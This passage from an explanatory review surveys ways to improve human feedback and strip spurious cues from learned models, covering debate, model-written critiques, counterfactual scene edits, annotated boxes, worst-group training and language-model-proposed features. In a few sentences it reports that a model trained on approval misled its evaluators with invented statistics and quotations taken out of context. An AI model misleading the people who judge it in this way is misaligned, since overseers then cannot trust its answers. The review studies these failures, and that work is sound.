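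Farquhar and colleagues also cite an analysis in which taking the direction of greatest variation between the copies worked about 97–98% as well as the consistency loss, so the method had relied mainly on truth being prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) reduces the influence of added words by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, but it does not separate what a model has learned about the world from what it has learned about a character's opinions.

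A 2025 method by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues makes stronger use of consistency by searching for a whole set of labels that a language model can predict from one another, then training the model on them. It matched training on the benchmarks' own labels and beat training on crowdsourced ones at checking solutions to maths problems, recognising truthful answers and comparing chatbot answers. It failed when the property people wanted was not already prominent in the model, such as an arbitrary liking for poems that mention the sun. The method is much more useful in practice than the older one, but it has the same weakness where approval is more prominent than truth.

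### Helping the judge

The remaining replies try to make people better judges, which moves the labels from the novices' column towards the experts'.

*Splitting the task* suits work that people can judge in pieces. Suppose one of a program's ten functions contains an error, and a judge who inspects that function properly finds the error 90% of the time. A judge with time to inspect only three of the functions would catch the error 27% of the time. Ten judges who each inspect one function would catch it 90% of the time. They would still miss an error in how two correct functions fit together, and training on their approval would favour programs with errors of that kind. People also have to know how to divide the task, and the division they choose is feedback about what matters.

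*Model-written critiques* point the judge to possible errors. Wen and colleagues list several such aids, including test generation and debate, and note that researchers had tested most of them without subtle, misleading errors. William Saunders and colleagues' 2022 work on critiques is an exception. Debate has promising results on the same collection of reading questions. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models argued for opposite answers in front of people who could read only program-verified quotations from the passage. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate, and their accuracy improved when the researchers selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness.

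The debate result seems to conflict with the finding that training on approval made people worse judges. The main difference may be that a debater has an opponent. An invented statistic helps a model that argues alone, but in a debate the other side gains by exposing it. The studies also differ in how much time judges had and how the researchers optimised the models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of an opponent. A debate over a passage also gives judges information they lack rather than skill. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with weaker language models as judges. On questions of this kind, debate beat having the judge answer without help, but results were mixed when the judge already had all the information.

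Christiano and colleagues doubt that any such assistance would be enough in the worst case, because gradient descent may find useful knowledge with far less computation than any process that has to explain itself to people. In their example, a network that could explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train than one that only predicts how it folds. The chess experiment is slight evidence against this view, since people did learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but the researchers had deliberately selected teachable ones.

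*Models that propose features* would leave people with a narrower job. Crome already has a language model list what should make an answer good, but the same model also checks the rewrites. People could do part of that checking if the proposed features are easier to verify than the answer. For example, a text search can verify that a quotation appears in the passage, and a single run can show whether a program fails on an empty list. Such checks would catch invented quotations and some faulty programs, but they would miss a real quotation taken out of context, which was another way the reading model misled its evaluators. And if the model that proposes the features has itself learned from people's approval, it may list the features that make an answer look right.

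## Can people name the cue and leave its removal to a machine?

In hybrid methods, a person supplies a little knowledge about what may vary, and an automatic procedure applies it to all the data. For example, a robot's owner knows that the colour of a mug does not matter but has no time to demonstrate the task with a mug of every colour. A program can generate mugs of every colour, but it needs the owner's knowledge because it cannot tell whether colour matters.

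### Explaining a single failure

*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that learned its policy directly from demonstrations, without a reward model. The robot has handled only ceramic and metal mugs, and it crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The repair takes three steps.

1. *Diagnosis.* The user demonstrates the task once in the scene where the robot failed. A program then looks for the smallest edit to the scene after which the robot's own policy would act as the user did, to within a tolerance ε at every time step.
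2. *Feedback.* The user watches the failure next to the success in the edited scene, where the mug is ceramic, and says whether the material should matter.
3. *Adaptation.* If it should not, the program copies the demonstration with every possible material, keeps the user's actions and trains the policy on the copies.

One answer can turn a single demonstration into many. In the largest test environment, a simulated arm puts one object on another, and objects come in 81 colours and 29 shapes. If an object's colour and shape don't matter, one demonstration can become 81 × 29 = 2,349.

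In a pilot study without the edited scene, the researchers asked five people which properties mattered in these tabletop tasks, and none did better than chance. Two listed too many properties, such as the colours of both objects when only the shapes mattered, because they were unsure what would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. When the instruction was to put an object on the blue pan, they chose the target's colour but not its shape, because they did not imagine the target could be anything but a pan.

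If someone lists too many features, the program leaves a correlated cue in place. If they list too few, it erases an intended feature by training the robot to put things on any blue object.

The main study had 20 participants, who each saw 12 failures. With the edited scene, they identified the property behind the failure significantly more often in all three test environments (p < 0.001). This is not surprising, since the edited scene differs from the original in exactly that property, so in effect the program identifies the cue and the person decides whether it matters. The paper calls the design between-subjects but describes the edited scene as a step after the unaided answer, so a second attempt may explain part of the gain.

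People were less reliable at that decision. When the changed property mattered, as in "go to the blue object", they rejected the edited scene 79% of the time. In the other 21%, the program would have trained the robot to ignore something the user had asked for. The training experiments did not measure this harm, because they used only tasks in which the changed property was irrelevant. In those tasks, Peng and colleagues simulated users who were right as often as the real participants, and the policy improved as the answers became more accurate.

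### Marking what matters in an image

In EXPAND, a method by Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a person judges an agent's actions in a video game as good or bad and draws boxes around the objects that matter. The program makes five copies of each judged image and blurs everything outside the boxes to different degrees. (The printed formula blurs the inside, but the text makes clear that this is a slip.) The judgement applies to the copies too, and an extra loss penalises any change in the agent's estimates:

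$$L = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \big|Q(s,a) - Q(f_i(s),a)\big|$$

Here Q(s, a) is the future reward that the agent expects from action a in image s, fᵢ(s) is a blurred copy of s, and 𝒜 is the set of actions. The method treats everything outside the boxes as a cue, so nobody has to name one.

In most of the experiments, the trainer was a program. Compared with agents that received only good-or-bad judgements, EXPAND needed about 35% less experience to play two of five games almost perfectly. In Montezuma's Revenge it was no better than one of those agents. Blurring or cropping the images without regard to the boxes did not help and sometimes made results worse, so the gain came from the boxes.

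Three graduate students then trained agents on a driving game for at most 30 minutes. An object detector had already marked the cars and lanes, so the students mainly had to remove irrelevant marks. They gave 2,026 judgements on average when they also marked objects and 2,405 when they gave judgements alone, but the agents trained with marks still learned faster.

These tests measured how fast the agents learned. They did not test the agents under a shift or with wrong marks. Under the loss, if the trainer fails to mark a car ahead, the agent learns to give each action the same value whether the car is sharp or blurred. The program also applies each mark to the frames from roughly the preceding two seconds, which spreads the mistake to those frames. Other frames in which the trainer did mark the car would partly correct it.

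### Variables missing from the data

Sometimes the cue is unreliable because of an unrecorded variable. Obesity predicts heart disease in most people, but smokers are often thin and still at high risk, so a model trained on the general population may fail in a clinic for former smokers. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, had people guess the missing variable. An annotator sees an input x with its label y and writes what else might explain the label, such as "probably a smoker". This is one way to obtain the side information that *ZIN* needs.

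A program converts these reasons, c, into vectors, so that similar reasons lie close together. Training then minimises the loss on the worst group that makes up at least a share α of the data:

$$\min_\theta \ \max_{Q} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim Q}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\mid x, c\big]\Big]$$

where Q ranges over all such groups. The inner average means that a group must consist of examples with particular inputs and reasons, and cannot simply collect whichever examples the model got wrong. The final model receives only x, so nobody has to annotate new cases.

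Suppose 100 of 1,000 digit images are upside down and have a loss of 2.0, while the rest have a loss of 0.1. The average loss is 0.29. With α = 0.2, the worst group contains the 100 upside-down images and 100 others, with an average loss of 1.05, so training concentrates on the upside-down ones.

Annotators need the label because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. In a simulated medical task, sampling the missing variable without using the label did not make the model more robust.

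In the digit experiment, 10% of 4,000 training images were upside down and about 10% had a part erased, and every test image was upside down. Online workers answered the question "What transformation do you think happened to the image?" A simple linear classifier gave these results:

| Training | Accuracy on rotated digits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43% |
| Worst group, workers' reasons randomly shuffled | 42% |
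| Worst group, workers' reasons | 48% |
| Worst group, true transformation | 52% |

Using the workers' reasons gained 5 of the 9 points that using the true variable could gain. But the question gave the workers a strong hint that something might have happened to the image.

A harder task was predicting from officers' notes whether a police stop in New York led to an arrest. Most training stops were in Manhattan and all test stops were in Brooklyn. Workers explained each outcome without knowing the location, and training on their explanations raised accuracy from 60.5% to 62%. Using the true location instead raised it by just under 4 points. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the explanations carried information about location, because a model predicted the borough with 64.8% accuracy from the notes and explanations, against 61.3% from the notes alone. But a model given the notes and the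 arrest label reached 65.9%, and the workers had seen the label, so their explanations may have added little beyond it.

The theory explains why annotators need not name the right variable. Compared with training on the true variable, the increase in worst-group loss is at most

$$R\,(K_f K_g - 1) + \frac{LM}{\alpha}\,\big(A_f K_g + A_g\big)$$

R is the best worst-group loss achievable with the true variable, M is the largest possible loss, and L limits how fast the loss can change between similar examples. K_f and K_g measure how much distances stretch when translating between the true variable and the written reasons. If these distances match, the first term is zero, so words that differ wherever the boroughs differ would do as well as the boroughs' names. A_f and A_g measure the noise in the reasons. The bound divides this noise by α, which multiplies it by five at α = 0.2 and by ten at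 α = 0.1, so protecting smaller groups requires better annotators.

### Language models in place of people

Crome used a language model to list what should make an answer good. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses one to list what should not matter in a text classification task. The model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. A statistical filter then keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

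The classifier may not use every pattern in the data, so GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning. A second language model checks the rewrites, and the pattern counts as a cue only if the classifier's prediction shifts. Finally, the program groups the training texts by label and pattern and retrains the classifier's last layer on equal numbers from each group.

One test used online comments labelled as toxic or not, where mentions of groups such as religions correlate with toxicity. The table shows results for BERT, with accuracy on the combination of label and identity where it was lowest.

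| Source of the groups | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Single words most associated with a label | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| The same words after the statistical filter | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Language model's proposals, unfiltered | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| Language model's proposals, filtered and tested | 71.8% | 91.0% |
| People's identity labels (an earlier study) | 70.1% | not given |

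The language model did about as well as hand labelling, although the hand-labelling figure comes from another paper. Its patterns covered six of the eight hand-labelled identities, missing "male" and "female". The filtering contributed as much as the language model, since the model's unfiltered proposals did worse than filtered single words. The full method is not always better, because with a different way of retraining, groups based on single words beat it by 3.4 points.

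The language model was less reliable at judging relevance. For film reviews and similar texts, many of the patterns that passed the filter were sentiment words, which are central to the task. The rewriting test then rejected all 13 patterns that were common enough to test, because the classifier's prediction hardly changed when the rest of the text still expressed the same opinion.

Ravuru and Srivastava compared the model that judged the edits with human annotators. It agreed with the majority of them on 80.3% of 1,350 sentence pairs, all from a collection chosen because people disagree about the pairs in it. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

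They also ran the search on RewardBench 2, a set of preference comparisons for testing reward models, but without a reward model to test the patterns on. They found links between the preferred answer and length, headings and other formatting. Among safety questions, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, and the verdict was the same whenever this pattern occurred. People usually want a chatbot to refuse a harmful request, so the pattern mixes an intended feature (the refusal) with a possible cue (the apology). Removing the whole pattern as a cue could make a reward model less safe.

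Requiring every pattern to be a program also limits which cues the search can find. A program can count headings but can't easily detect flattery, and Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style among the cues their method misses.

### Choosing which question to ask

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 100 papers on robot learning in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* and concluded that learning representations closer to people's own always takes more human effort. Asking people well-chosen questions can reduce that effort.

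Suppose a learner thinks two rewards are equally likely, one based only on size, with weights (2, 0), and one based only on colour, with weights (0, 2). Another comparison between a large red box and a small blue one gives no information about which reward is right, because both give the large box a 0.88 probability of being preferred. If the large box is blue and the small one red, the size reward gives the large box a probability of 0.88 and the colour reward gives it 0.12, so the answer provides 0.47 of the 1 bit needed to identify the reward. Asking "should colour matter?" provides 0.26 bits if people answer correctly 79% of the time, and 0.71 bits if they do so 95% of the time. The direct question is better only if people answer it correctly more than 88% of the time, or if nobody can produce the large blue box.

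Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, automate a similar choice for a robot that should avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way to a goal. Their program groups similar situations and asks more questions about the groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It then chooses among up to seven formats, including approving an action, correcting it and demonstrating a better one. Each format f gets the score

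$$\frac{\psi(f)\,V_f}{C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\varepsilon}}$$

where ψ is the probability that the person will answer in that format, V is how much such answers have taught the robot so far, C is their cost, t is the round and n is how often the person has already used the format. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. (The paper prints V in the denominator, which would favour the least informative format and is presumably an error.)

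Suppose that in round 10 the first term is 0.18 for approvals and 0.10 for corrections, and the person has given six approvals and three corrections. The second term adds 0.62 for approvals and 0.88 for corrections. The totals are 0.80 and 0.98, so the program asks for a correction.

In four simulated tasks, this approach caused about as many side effects as the alternatives, or fewer. It could also make the robot overcautious. In one task where some side effects were unavoidable, the average cost of reaching the goal was 63.0, compared with 54.5 for a robot that knew the true penalties and 36.0 for one that ignored them. The best order of formats differed between tasks, which is a reason to choose formats during training. But a program gave nearly all the answers, and the method assumes that every answer is accurate. With real people, the score would need to account for each format's error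 rate.

### What the automatic step does to mistakes

A hybrid method has the strengths of both parts only if the automatic step does not magnify the person's mistakes, which depends on how much data one answer covers. In the earlier box example, 10% of people's reasons wrongly named colour, and swapping the unmentioned features gave weights of 1.71 for size and 0.29 for colour. The reward still ranked the large box first because every comparison had its own reason, so the mistakes were mixed with correct reasons.

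If one answer covers the whole data set, nine users in ten get a reward based on size alone, and one in ten gets a reward based on colour alone. The average probability of preferring a large blue box to a small red one is about 0.80 in both cases, but with a single answer all the damage falls on the tenth of users whose robots consistently choose the wrong box. Polling other people would not help if the question is about one user's taste. Showing the user how the retrained robot behaves in a few edited scenes before it goes back to work might help.

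Srivastava and colleagues varied the quality of the human input by shuffling between 2% and 75% of the workers' reasons. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line on both tasks. On the digits, a line from 48% with no shuffling to 42% with complete shuffling means that accuracy drops about 0.6 points for each tenth of the reasons that is wrong. So the automatic step did not make up for even random errors, although each one did little harm. Shuffling does not imitate mistakes that people share. If no annotator thought of rotation, the reasons would not distinguish the rotated digits from the others.

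*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) offers a more optimistic result. Its method trains a model to rely less on features that annotations mark as irrelevant, and the paper reports that this works particularly well when annotations are noisy. It also says the method depends on finding the cues reliably and marking them accurately.

How a method enforces an answer also matters. Worst-group training only changes how much each example counts, so the digit classifier scored just one point below ordinary training even when the reasons were completely shuffled. Augmentation treats a property as irrelevant, which can remove a cue entirely but can also remove something the person wanted to keep.
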